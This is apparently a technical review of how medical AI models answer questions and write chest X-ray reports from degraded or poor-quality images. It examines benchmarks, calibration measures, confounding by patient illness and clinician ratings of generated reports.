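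### Confidence measured by repetition

Liu's group also measured whether the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy. They did not ask the models how confident they were. They put each question to a model ten times and measured how far the answers agreed. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of runs that chose option *i* and *K* is the number of options, confidence on question *x* is:

$$C(x) = 1 - \frac{H(x)}{\log K}, \qquad H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

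*H* is the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when all ten agree and log *K* when they are spread evenly. The calibration shift is average confidence minus accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{calib}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} C(x) - \text{accuracy}$$

Here *D* is the set of questions, and a positive shift is meant to indicate overconfidence. Liu's group report that the shift was positive for all 40 models at every level and grew from intact to severely corrupted images. At the severe level, less accurate models tended to have larger shifts. The group call this an "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves.

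The shift can grow even when confidence falls, provided accuracy falls further. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 6.0 points, so its shift would have grown even if its confidence had fallen by 5. Confidence and accuracy are also on different scales. Suppose a model is right in eight runs out of ten on every four-option question and picks the same wrong option in the other two. Its most common answer appears in 80% of runs and its accuracy is 80%, yet *C* is only 0.64, so the formula classes the model as underconfident. The change in the shift from one level to the next is therefore more informative than the size of the shift at any one level.

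The result is relevant to the theory that models fall back on prevalence. The group sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which normally means in proportion to the model's own probabilities. A model that could not use the image and relied on a prevalence of 29% would answer "absent" in about seven runs out of ten, and its confidence on a yes/no question would be only about 0.13. If the answers keep agreeing while accuracy falls, the model is probably misreading the image or favoring a default answer more strongly than the training frequencies justify. However, the severely degraded images were still readable, so even a model that relied on prevalence should have done so only in part.

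A model's answer probabilities may give a better warning of errors than repeated answers. Hao and Floresca found that, at the blur level where MedGemma became unreliable on radiology questions, the median entropy of its answer probabilities was 0.36 for wrong answers and 0.11 for right ones. An entropy cut-off would have caught some of the errors, but 11 of the 128 answers were wrong despite having low entropy.

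### Longer answers about streaked CT scans

In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built RobustMed-Bench, a benchmark of CT, MRI and X-ray images with simulated faults. The paper's main results are for sparse-view CT, in which the scanner takes fewer projections to reduce radiation dose or scan time and the image develops regular streaks. On these scans, they scored fixed-choice answers by accuracy and open-ended answers by ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference answer.

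| Model | Closed questions, intact | Closed, streaked | Open questions, intact | Open, streaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 78.2% | 49.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 65.7% | 34.8 | 29.1 |
| InternVL-3-9B | 75.7% | 64.3% | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 60.7% | 45.0 | 31.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 75.1 | 59.8 |

Every model's performance fell proportionally more on open questions than on closed ones. The difference was clearest for Lingshu, whose accuracy on closed questions fell by 1.4 points (probably four answers, since the percentages fit 280 questions), while its score on open questions fell by 15.3 points. Lingshu had trained on data from SLAKE, the source of these questions, and may have learned which of the offered answers is usually right.

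This seems to contradict the stable captions in Cui's study, but text length could explain much of the difference. One wrong word can remove most of the score of an open answer, which may be only a word or two long, but it barely changes the score of a long caption or a full report.

The group also added typing errors to the questions while leaving the scans intact. InternVL's accuracy on closed questions fell by 16.4 points with the typing errors, compared with 11.4 with the streaks. A fall in accuracy on corrupted scans can therefore reflect a generally fragile model as well as lost visual evidence.

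### Matching a noisy film to a report

Some report generators borrow text from the reports on similar scans, so they need to find suitable reports even when a scan is degraded. Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedProbCLIP*, tested this search step on MIMIC-CXR by using four models to match scans to their reports. On clean scans, MedProbCLIP ranked the correct report first in 21.0% of cases and in the top ten in 58.9%. The next best model, CXR-CLIP, scored 17.1% and 55.0%.

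The group then applied blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness and contrast. Noise did the most damage, and even mild noise substantially reduced the performance of all four models. MedProbCLIP generally declined more smoothly than the others, some of which appeared to improve at certain levels of blur. The group interpret these apparent improvements as unstable rankings.

A lower retrieval score does not necessarily mean more false findings, because the test counts only the patient's own report as correct, and another patient's report may describe the same disease. Still, even with clean films, the top result belonged to the wrong examination in nearly four cases out of five. If noise also makes the retrieved reports less clinically similar to the patient's own, a system that copies from them will have more wrong findings to copy.

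MedProbCLIP represents each film as a range of possible positions instead of a single point, and a wide range is meant to indicate uncertainty. Elallaf and colleagues found that its results were more reliable when it could skip the queries with the highest uncertainty. They reported this separately from the corruption tests, so it is unclear whether the model would assign high uncertainty to noisy films and skip them.

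### From short answers to full reports

The loss of visual information should also affect report generation. Report models use the same kinds of image encoder as models that answer questions, and if noise prevents an encoder from distinguishing pneumonia from healthy lungs, the language model that receives its output cannot recover the distinction. The amount of noise needed will vary with the encoder, its training images and the size to which the software shrinks the X-ray.

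Error rates measured on short-answer questions do not carry over to full reports, because each report contains many statements. Suppose a model checks for 12 findings, all of them absent, and corruption lowers its specificity on each from 98% to 96%. If the errors are independent, the share of reports with at least one fabrication rises from 22% to 39%. Errors in real reports probably cluster, so fewer reports would contain one. Even so, a two-point drop in specificity per question could matter far more in a report than in a benchmark.

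The balance between fabrications and omissions also does not carry over to generated reports. A question names the finding and usually demands an answer, whereas a report can omit a finding by not mentioning it. The Claude models' false alarms are more likely to carry over than MedGemma's false "no" answers, because Cheng's group explain the false alarms by how the film looks. However, the models were choosing between only two categories.

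Researchers would also have to redefine agreement between repeated answers, comparing drafts of a report finding by finding. Ten drafts can describe the same effusion in different words, or share nine sentences about normal anatomy but differ on the one finding that matters.

The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, are older than those in use in December 2026. Newer models may read noisy films better, so the figures are poor estimates of current error rates. They may also decline to answer more often. Unless a test records these refusals separately from missed disease, they lower the model's measured sensitivity, as they did for GPT-4o.

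## Studies of radiographs that were poor when taken

Software that degrades images usually adds one fault at a time, but a bedside film can be rotated, underexposed and crossed by wires all at once. *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* appears to be the only published study that scores whole generated reports on films that were poor when taken. Its Low-quality Radiology Report Generation benchmark (LRRG) sorts MIMIC-CXR films by quality and scores the reports that models write from each group. The paper concludes that models get consistently worse as quality falls, but its figures only partly support this. The patients with the worst films were also sicker, which affects the scores in ways that are hard to correct for.

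### How the benchmark sorts films

LRRG's developers built an automated grader on an existing vision-language model and used it to find poor-quality radiographs in MIMIC-CXR. They used three levels of quality and four test sets.

| Test set | Films | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,780 | good films from stationary machines |
| Mild | 515 | routine faults, such as slight mispositioning or minor motion |
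| Severe | 514 | films of patients who could barely cooperate, for example because they were very breathless or could not get up |
| Auxiliary | 669 | poor films from MIMIC-CXR's official test portion |

Each model received a single frontal film, with no side view and no earlier scan or report to copy from.

Radiologists could probably still get some information from most of the 514 films in the severe set. In *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked 75,216 MIMIC-CXR images by hand and found only 22 that radiologists could not properly interpret and would want retaken. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 110 such images, far fewer than 514.

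The benchmark also uses the exposure deviation index, a standard reading from digital X-ray machines. *Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters* defines it as:

$$\text{DI} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{\text{EI}}{\text{EI}_T}$$

*EI* is the exposure index, which tracks the radiation reaching the detector, and *EI*<sub>*T*</sub> is the target for that type of examination. A deviation index of 0 means the exposure was on target. The detector received about half the intended radiation at −3 and about double at +3. The hospital or the manufacturer sets the target, and *Bridging TG‐116 and TG‐232* warns that the deviation index's usefulness depends on how well they set it.

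A film can also have a deviation index of 0 and still be rotated, cropped or taken on a shallow breath. This gap is serious because staff reject chest films mainly for bad positioning and bad framing of the beam, according to *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs*.

### A check that a useless grader would pass

LRRG's developers tested the grader on 100 retake pairs, each consisting of a rejected film and the better one that staff took of the same patient minutes later. The paper reports 99% agreement but counts a tie as a pass, so a grader that gave every film the same level would score 100%.

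A grader that picked one of the three levels at random would pass about two times in three, so the 99% pass rate shows that this grader almost never rated the retake as the worse film. It doesn't show that the grader detects poor films. The share of pairs in which the retake got a strictly better level would be a better measure of that.

*Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) tested how well 23 models judge medical image quality. The models trailed human experts most on mild faults and close comparisons, so LRRG's sorting is probably least reliable in separating standard films from mild ones.

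Quality scores designed for photographs would not be a safe substitute. *RIQE* (2026) fitted such a score to ordinary photographs and tested it on 1,000 CT images that five radiologists had rated. With the settings published for NIQE, a common photographic score, the score tended to be worse for the images that the radiologists preferred. Results may differ for chest films, but it would be unsafe to assume so.

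### What happened to the scores

The table shows the results for R2GenGPT, a dedicated report model, and GPT-5.2, a general one. Precision is the share of the draft's findings that also appear in the reference report, and recall is the share of the reference report's findings that also appear in the draft. Both measures use the CheXbert labels.

| Model and score | Standard | Mild | Severe | Auxiliary |
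|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2GenGPT, BLEU-4 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.095 | 0.107 |
| R2GenGPT, precision | 0.337 | 0.353 | 0.320 | 0.329 |
| R2GenGPT, recall | 0.254 | 0.288 | 0.274 | 0.280 |
| R2GenGPT, label F1 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.275 | 0.286 |
| R2GenGPT, RadGraph F1 | 0.279 | 0.255 | 0.269 | 0.263 |
| GPT-5.2, BLEU-4 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, precision | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.210 | 0.218 |
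| GPT-5.2, recall | 0.203 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2, label F1 | 0.185 | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.2, RadGraph F1 | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.162 | 0.153 |

These scores do not decline consistently as the films get worse. R2GenGPT's BLEU-4 fell by a quarter from standard to mild films, then rose slightly on severe ones. Its label F1 was highest on mild films and identical on standard and severe ones. GPT-5.2 also had its highest label F1 on mild films, and its loss on severe ones was 0.008. Its BLEU-4 was close to zero on all films, which reflects its writing style more than the quality of the films.

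The same table covers four versions of Qwen3-VL, another general model: two sizes, each with and without extra training on radiology reports. With R2GenGPT and GPT-5.2, that makes six models trained without the dual-loop strategy, the developers' own remedy. From standard to severe films, label F1 rose for all four Qwen3-VL versions, stayed the same for R2GenGPT and fell for GPT-5.2. Recall rose for all six models, so their drafts left out a slightly smaller share of the real findings on the worst films. Precision rose for three and fell for three.

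RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore, however, fell for all six models. These scores are the best evidence here that poor films hurt report generation, because they cover more of the report than 14 labels do. But the losses were small, between 0.010 and 0.021 for RadGraph F1. R2GenGPT also scored better by both measures on films with severe quality problems than on those with mild ones, which we would not expect if poor quality were the main cause of the losses.

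The changes are also small compared with the errors the models make on good films. Taken at face value, R2GenGPT's averages mean that about 66% of the positive findings in its drafts had no match in the reference on standard films, and 68% on severe ones. The model left out about 75% of the reference's findings on standard films and 73% on severe ones.

Even these percentages are rough. R2GenGPT's F1 is lower than the usual formula gives for its precision and recall, so the developers must have averaged over labels or over reports. If they averaged over labels, rare findings strongly affect the score. A finding present in 4% of the severe films would appear in about 20 of them, and one extra miss would lower its recall by five points. The table has no confidence intervals, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between sets of about 515 films could easily be due to chance.

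### How illness gets into the comparison

LRRG compares sets of films from different patients. The standard films came from stationary machines, which are mostly used for patients well enough to travel to them, and the severe films showed more disease and more devices than the mild ones. A model's score can therefore differ between sets even if image quality has no effect on it.

Comparing films by type of X-ray machine instead would not help much. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* describes an emergency department where patients stood at a fixed unit for posterior-anterior (PA) films and lay down for anterior-posterior (AP) films, which were taken with a portable unit and the beam entering from the front. The type of machine therefore changed along with the patient's posture, the direction of the beam and how ill the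 patient was.

Illness alone could explain the lower text scores. Reports on healthy chests consist largely of stock sentences, which a model can easily match. Sicker patients have longer and more varied reports, so a model's draft would match those reports less closely even if every radiograph were sharp.

Higher prevalence partly explains the rise in label F1, because F1 increases with prevalence. Recall also rose, but prevalence alone doesn't change recall, which is the share of real cases that the model reports. Unless the rise in recall was due to chance, something else must have caused it, and there are at least three possible causes.

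Severe disease is easier to see. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) divided findings into subtypes with a radiologist's help and found that report-generation models were more likely to miss small effusions on one side. The pattern held for a second model and on MIMIC-CXR. If films of severe disease show more large effusions, a model would find a greater share of the effusions on those films without being any better at reading poor films.

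Models can also infer a diagnosis from medical devices in the image. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain in the chest, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that one image classifier's area under the curve for pneumothorax was 0.940 on films with a drain and 0.770 on films without one. A report model that relied on drains would score well on treated patients, but it would tend to miss new cases, which are the urgent ones, and to report a pneumothorax that had already resolved if the drain was still in place.

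Finally, a model may treat the appearance of a bedside film as a sign of disease. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) examined which chest films were hard for a classifier. For effusion, AP films were hard when the patient was healthy and easy when the patient had an effusion, as one would expect if the classifier leaned towards disease on AP films. This pattern isn't general, because for another condition in the same study, the AP films of patients with the disease were the hard ones.

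Better recall would be harmless if it came from the disease being obvious. But a model that infers disease from drains or from the look of a bedside radiograph would also fabricate more findings, and the benchmark's scores don't show which explanation is right.

Illness can also lower scores. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) estimated how likely each patient was to have a finding before the scan, then compared the quarter at lowest risk with the quarter at highest risk. The classifiers' area under the curve fell from 0.900 in the lowest-risk quarter to 0.812 in the highest for oedema, and from 0.831 to 0.738 for atelectasis. Patients at high risk often have other diseases that look similar on a film. They probably also have worse films, so some of the apparent effect of illness may be due to image quality.

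### How many fabrications the precision figures could hide

Precision looks like a measure of fabrication, but it also depends on how many patients have the finding. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of patients without a finding for whom the draft reports it, is:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

*P* is precision, *R* is recall and *π* is prevalence. Suppose that R2GenGPT's averages described a single finding, and that 10% of patients had it in both the mild and the severe sets. The false-alarm rate would rise only slightly, from 5.9% in the mild set to 6.5% in the severe set. If 15% of patients in the severe set had the finding, the rate there would be 10.3%, about three quarters higher than in the mild set, even though the published scores would be the same.

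The 15% is made up for illustration, and averages over many findings don't behave exactly like one finding. But severe films did show more disease than mild ones, so the true change for R2GenGPT is more likely to be above the first estimate than below it. This is the best hint of extra fabrication in LRRG. LRRG's developers could test it by publishing specificity for each label and each set.

### Other studies that could have made the comparison

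No other study seems to have published separate scores for generated reports from portable and fixed machines, or from adequate and inadequate films. Several had the data to do so. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five report models on 478 emergency patients, 241 with AP films and 237 with PA films. Every patient had a CT scan the same day, so the researchers could check drafts against the CT findings instead of another reading of the same film. They broke down their results by sex, age and the experience of the radiologist who wrote the original report, but not by type of film. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* also gives subgroup results only by sex, age and race.

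Some developers remove poor films from their datasets. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, a report-generation model trained on about 2.1 million examinations from the Mayo Clinic. The team used software to discard about 6% of the images as outliers, including noisy, blank, very dark and very bright images and some that were not chest films. When an examination had several images of the same view, the team generally kept only the latest. This is a reasonable way to clean training data, but if a technologist had repeated a film, it usually removed the first attempt. Results on a set cleaned this way are weak evidence of how a model would perform on the films that hospitals struggle with.

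Sharma's group break down one result by the number of devices, a crude proxy for intensive care. MAIRA-X was better than the older MAIRA-2 at counting lines and tubes, and the gap grew with the number present, reaching 25 percentage points or more for patients with at least three. This compares two models on the same radiographs, so it doesn't show whether either one gets worse when the radiograph is poor.

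### How retake pairs could separate quality from illness

The 100 retake pairs are potentially the most useful part of LRRG, but the paper uses them to check the grader when it could have used them to test the report models directly. A patient's disease hardly changes in the few minutes between films, so if a model writes one draft from the rejected film and another from the retake, any consistent difference between the drafts should come from the films.

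For fabrications, the researchers would take the pairs in which the patient does not have a given finding. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the draft from the poor film reports it, *c* the number in which only the draft from the better film does, and *n* the number of pairs. The effect of poor quality on the fabrication rate is then:

$$\frac{b-c}{n}$$

Pairs in which both drafts invent the finding, or neither does, cancel out. Omissions are compared the same way, using the patients who do have the finding. Illness, prevalence and devices do not affect the comparison unless staff moved a device between the two exposures.

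Suppose 80 of the 100 patients have no effusion. The model falsely reports one on 12 of their poor films and 6 of their retakes, including both films for 4 patients. Then *b* is 8, *c* is 2 and the fabrication rate is 15% on the poor films, double the 7.5% on the retakes. A split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. A hundred pairs are enough to detect a very large effect on a common finding but not a doubling like this one, and they would be almost useless for pneumothorax.

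Far more pairs may already exist. Aranya, Najafirad and Desai (2026) found in *GRCD* that 10.8% of the examinations in Chest ImaGenome, an annotated version of MIMIC-CXR, contain two or more AP images, which they interpret as retakes for quality. They deleted all 25,175 resulting pairs because they wanted to study change over time. Some of the pairs are probably not quality retakes, since the example in the paper comes from the placement of a feeding tube, when staff may take several films to follow the tube down. Someone would have to decide for each pair, without seeing the drafts, which film is worse and why.

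The two films in each pair also share one report. The radiologist may have written it after looking at both, so it can include an effusion that only the better film shows. If a draft from the poor film left out this effusion, that would count as an omission, although no reader could have seen the effusion on that film. This way of counting is right for studying what happens to the patient, but to judge whether the model misread the film, a radiologist would first have to read the poor film alone.

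Many rejected films are good enough to diagnose from, including 93.1% of the chest rejects in a study that *AAPM task group report 305* cites. If LRRG's 100 rejects were similar, only about seven would be inadequate for diagnosis. Operators also differ in which films they reject, as Matsubara, Teramoto and colleagues (2025) point out for films taken on a shallow breath (*Retaking assessment system based on the inspiratory state of chest X-ray image*). A study would need to grade how much the two films in each pair differ in quality, because otherwise a weak effect could mean only that they were about equally good.

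Drafts can also differ between two good films, so the study would need a comparison group of such pairs. *Reproducibility of abnormality detection on chest radiographs using convolutional neural network* is a precedent from older detection software. It used pairs of chest radiographs taken a short time apart to test whether the software produced the same result for both.

Retakes will always underrepresent the patients who matter most here, those who cannot sit up or hold a breath, because a second attempt would often be no better. A CT scan from the same day is a better check on the draft report for these patients, and Lim's group already has 241 AP films with a same-day CT.

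## What clinicians found when they reviewed generated reports

Automated scores can stay high even when a generated report reverses the diagnosis, so reviews by clinicians who compare the reports with the scans are more trustworthy. No published study seems to have had clinicians rate reports generated from the same scans at different levels of image quality. Existing reviews come from emergency departments, intensive care and routine hospital work, where poor scans are common, but they appear to combine ratings for reports from good and poor scans, so they provide only indirect evidence about degraded scans.

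Much of this evidence has other weaknesses. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, collected 101 peer-reviewed studies of report-writing systems, 36 of them on chest X-rays. They judged none at low risk of bias and 86 at high or serious risk. They could not pool the results for any outcome because no two studies had measured the same outcome in compatible ways.

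### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

Lim and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, in 478 adults with fever or respiratory symptoms at Seoul National University Hospital. They tested AIRead, a closed model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, and four open models: Alibaba's Lingshu, Microsoft's MAIRA-2, Google's MedGemma and Harvard's MedVersa. Each model received one frontal film per patient, with no clinical information or earlier scan.

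Three thoracic radiologists then rated the five drafts for every film and the report that a radiologist had written at the time. They could see the film but did not know where each report came from.

One of the scales the raters used was RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology developed so that radiologists could check each other's work. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss and 3 means an unacceptable one. The letter "b" marks a miss that probably matters to the patient, so 3b is the worst score. The raters also judged whether a doctor could use the report with at most minor edits, whether it contained a hallucination and whether its language was clear.

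| Source | Median length | RADPEER 3b | Usable with at most minor edits | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 words | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 10 words | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| Lingshu | 32 words | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 words | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedGemma | 275 words | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
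| MedVersa | 46 words | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |

The clarity of a report's language did not indicate its accuracy. Lingshu and MedVersa had the best scores for clarity but also the most 3b ratings. Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces in the study, including a large one in a 26-year-old man with chest pain.

AIRead did better than the hospital's own radiologists, but the comparison favoured it in several ways. A doctors' strike from March 2024 left senior radiologists covering emergency shifts on top of their usual work. The raters also read all six reports on a film in one session, so a finding in a long draft could have made them notice that a five-word report omitted it. AIRead's training reports came largely from Korean hospitals and probably matched the style the raters preferred. At least one of the study's authors is also affiliated with Soombit.ai.

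The raters often disagreed about which reports were unacceptable. Lim and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For 3b ratings, kappa was 0.389 across all reports but only 0.069 for AIRead's. Given that kappa and the 5.3% rate, about 14% of AIRead's reports would have received a 3b from at least one of the three raters. The same calculation gives roughly 30% for the radiologists' reports. One expert's approval of a draft is therefore fairly weak evidence that another would approve it.

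### What counted as a hallucination

Lim's group counted a hallucination only when a report mentioned something a single frontal film cannot show, such as a lateral view, the patient's history, a comparison with an earlier scan or a measurement. One MedVersa draft, for example, mentioned a conversation with the patient's doctor. A falsely reported pneumothorax did not count, because a film can show a pneumothorax. The hallucination rates in the table are therefore not overall rates of fabrication or omission.

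This definition largely explains why the rates are so far below HalluCXR's 61.9% to 82.3%, which count any output with at least one fabricated or omitted label. The radiologists' 0.1% is also low partly because the group excluded 19 patients whose original reports contained comparisons, and left three more out of the hallucination count whose reports contained measurements. The one remaining "hallucination" was a false finding that one rater had miscategorized.

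Differences in design probably explain much of the spread between the models. MAIRA-2's developers built it to use a lateral view, an earlier study and the reason for the examination, but Lim's group left those inputs blank. AIRead works from a frontal film alone, so it should be less likely to mention those inputs.

The fabrications show up in a separate analysis, in which the group used software to extract the findings from each report and compared them with a CT scan from the same day. In the table below, "missed" is the share of patients with the finding on CT whose report did not mention it, and "invented" is the share of patients without the finding on CT whose report mentioned it.

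| Source | Effusion missed | Effusion invented | Lung opacity missed | Lung opacity invented | Enlarged heart missed | Enlarged heart invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 56.9% | 2.5% | 39.3% | 14.9% | 78.7% | 1.7% |
| AIRead | 31.7% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 29.4% | 13.3% | 22.1% |
| Lingshu | 78.7% | 9.8% | 83.7% | 10.9% | 13.3% | 38.5% |
| MAIRA-2 | 56.4% | 8.7% | 48.6% | 17.2% | 28.0% | 14.4% |
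| MedGemma | 28.2% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 52.5% | 26.7% | 18.9% |
| MedVersa | 52.0% | 2.9% | 60.7% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 12.7% |

AIRead reported an enlarged heart in 89 patients whose CT showed a normal one. Judged against CT, at least 18.6% of its 478 reports contained a false finding, although its hallucination rate was 0.3%. A hospital that took the hallucination rate as the rate of false findings would greatly underestimate how many reports contain one.

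Film technique may explain some of those false reports of an enlarged heart. Half of the films were anterior-posterior, a projection that magnifies the heart, and radiologists know to allow for that. But the hospital's radiologists also missed 79% of the hearts that were enlarged on CT, so they may have left the heart out of their very short reports. Reporting the results separately for each projection could have distinguished between these explanations.

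The "missed" columns overstate what a careful reader could have caught. CT shows small effusions and faint opacities that no one could see on a plain film, and the software may have mislabelled some reports. These problems affect all six sources, though, so the differences between them are still informative.

MedGemma's results show how little RADPEER scores reflect fabrication. The model, prompted with "Describe this X-ray", wrote very long drafts that listed many possible diagnoses. It invented a lung opacity in more than half of the patients who had none, yet its 3b rate was only about three points above the radiologists'. RADPEER mainly concerns missed findings, so a draft that names almost everything can still score well.

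Like any check against the same film, the clinicians' ratings of drafts from poor films can establish only whether a draft matches the film, not whether it is correct about the patient. If bad positioning hid an effusion, neither the model nor the raters could see it.

### Older patients as a rough stand-in for difficult films

Lim's group split the ratings by age. Older patients are probably less able to stand or hold a deep breath, so their films should be somewhat worse on average.

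| Source | 3b, under 65 | 3b, 65 and over | Hallucination, under 65 | Hallucination, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 9.3% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 4.8% | 5.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Lingshu | 37.4% | 47.5% | 9.2% | 12.5% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.0% | 30.7% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| MedGemma | 13.9% | 19.2% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MedVersa | 20.9% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Serious misses were more common in the older group for every source, and nearly twice as common for the radiologists and MAIRA-2. This could be because older patients had more disease to miss, even if their films were of the same quality.

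The hallucination columns are harder to explain by disease alone. Nothing in any of these films could show whether the patient had an earlier scan, yet MAIRA-2 and MedGemma produced clearly more unsupported content for older patients. One plausible reason is that radiologists refer to earlier scans more often when reporting on older and sicker people, and the models learned to associate such phrases with the look of those films. That would fit the theory that a film's general appearance influences what a model writes. This explanation is tentative, because longer drafts on complicated films also give a model more chances to add unsupported content.

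### Intensive-care films against other films

The comparison closest to a test of poor films involved Flamingo-CXR, a report model by Tanno and colleagues. Board-certified radiologists compared its reports with clinicians' reports and, according to *ChestX-Transcribe*, judged the model's equal or better in 56.1% of intensive-care cases and 77.7% of in- and outpatient cases. The systematic review by Huang and colleagues gives the counts as 170 of 303 and 233 of 300, and adds that clinically significant errors persisted.

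The gap of 21.6 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance. It is consistent with bedside films making the model less accurate, but the two groups differed in many ways besides image quality.

The cases seem to come from different countries. Mamdouh and colleagues list MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and IND1, from India, as the sources of Flamingo-CXR's training data. If the intensive-care cases came from MIMIC-CXR, they differed from the others in hospital, machines and reporting style as well as in patients. Only a third of MIMIC-CXR's images are portable films, so the "intensive-care" group may also have included many good films of patients who could stand.

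The comparison also depends on the quality and content of the clinician's report. Boston radiologists often compare a film with earlier ones, and a model that sees only the current film cannot do this reliably. A rater could prefer the clinician's report for that reason even if the model had read the film correctly. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) cites the Flamingo-CXR result as a sign that both model errors and differences in clinical practice lead clinicians to disagree with drafts.

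The mix of normal and abnormal films probably affects these ratings a great deal. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts rated MedGemma's drafts as good as or better than the original report for 68% of normal films but only 49% of abnormal ones. If 90% of Flamingo-CXR's intensive-care films were abnormal, compared with 40% of the others, that difference alone would produce a gap of 9.5 points at MedGemma's rates, a little under half of the observed gap.

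So illness is confounded with image quality, as it is in the benchmark of poor MIMIC-CXR films. The preference ratings also do not show whether the model invented more findings or missed more on the intensive-care films.

### Equal acceptability, different errors

Hwang and colleagues tested KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model, in three clinical settings. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes the study, in which seven thoracic radiologists rated the model's reports and those of human radiologists. The article gives only combined results for the three settings, with no breakdown by type of film.

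The raters accepted 88.4% of the model's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists', unchanged or with minor revision. They accepted 66.8% of the model's reports and 75.7% of the radiologists' without any revision. Most of the radiologists surveyed thought the model's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace human ones.

The nearly equal acceptance rates conceal quite different errors. On films with an abnormality that needed follow-up, the model had a sensitivity of 81.2% against the radiologists' 59.4%. Its specificity was 81%, against 93.6%. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have such an abnormality:

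| | KARA-CXR | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films reported as abnormal | 162 | 119 |
| Abnormal films missed | 38 | 81 |
| Normal films reported as abnormal | 152 | 51 |

In this example, the model misses fewer than half as many abnormal films as the radiologists but raises three times as many false alarms. If more than about 37% of patients had an abnormality, the model would make fewer errors in total. This result may not justify using the model in intensive care, even though most patients there are ill. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same on bedside films, and there is good reason to doubt that.

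A second chest X-ray study in the systematic review by Huang and colleagues had similar results. Raters accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports missed a finding.

An acceptance rate also depends on which flaws the researchers tolerate. In *CPVB-RG*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists assess their model's reports on 135 clinical cases, and they describe 89.6% of the reports as "overall correct". That figure combines the 60.7% that were completely correct with the 28.9% that had omissions the radiologists considered minor. Of the remaining 14 reports, eight mixed correct statements with errors or important omissions, and six contained nothing correct. The sample deliberately covered 14 types of finding, so these rates do not represent routine practice. The radiologists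 were collaborators on the project, and the results include no ratings of the human-written reports for comparison.

Reviewers expected 81% of MedGemma's drafts to lead to the same clinical decisions as the original report or better ones, while the other 19% might have led to worse decisions.

### Reading faster and accepting more

Most developers intend a radiologist to check every draft, so its errors matter mainly if the radiologist fails to correct them. In a study by Hong and colleagues, five radiologists read 758 chest films with and without drafts from an early version of AIRead. The drafts cut average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per film. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that the readers also became more sensitive to certain findings. A good draft can evidently draw attention to something the reader would have missed.

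Less experienced readers may also benefit from generated drafts. In a prospective study of Janus-Pro-CXR, junior radiologists either edited the model's drafts or wrote their own reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* gives mean quality scores of 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without, and RADPEER-based agreement scores of 4.30 and 4.14. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital issued it, a strong safeguard that a busy department might not keep.

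These averages do not show how readers behaved when the draft was wrong. If most drafts are right, using them can improve reports on average even if the wrong ones lead readers into errors.

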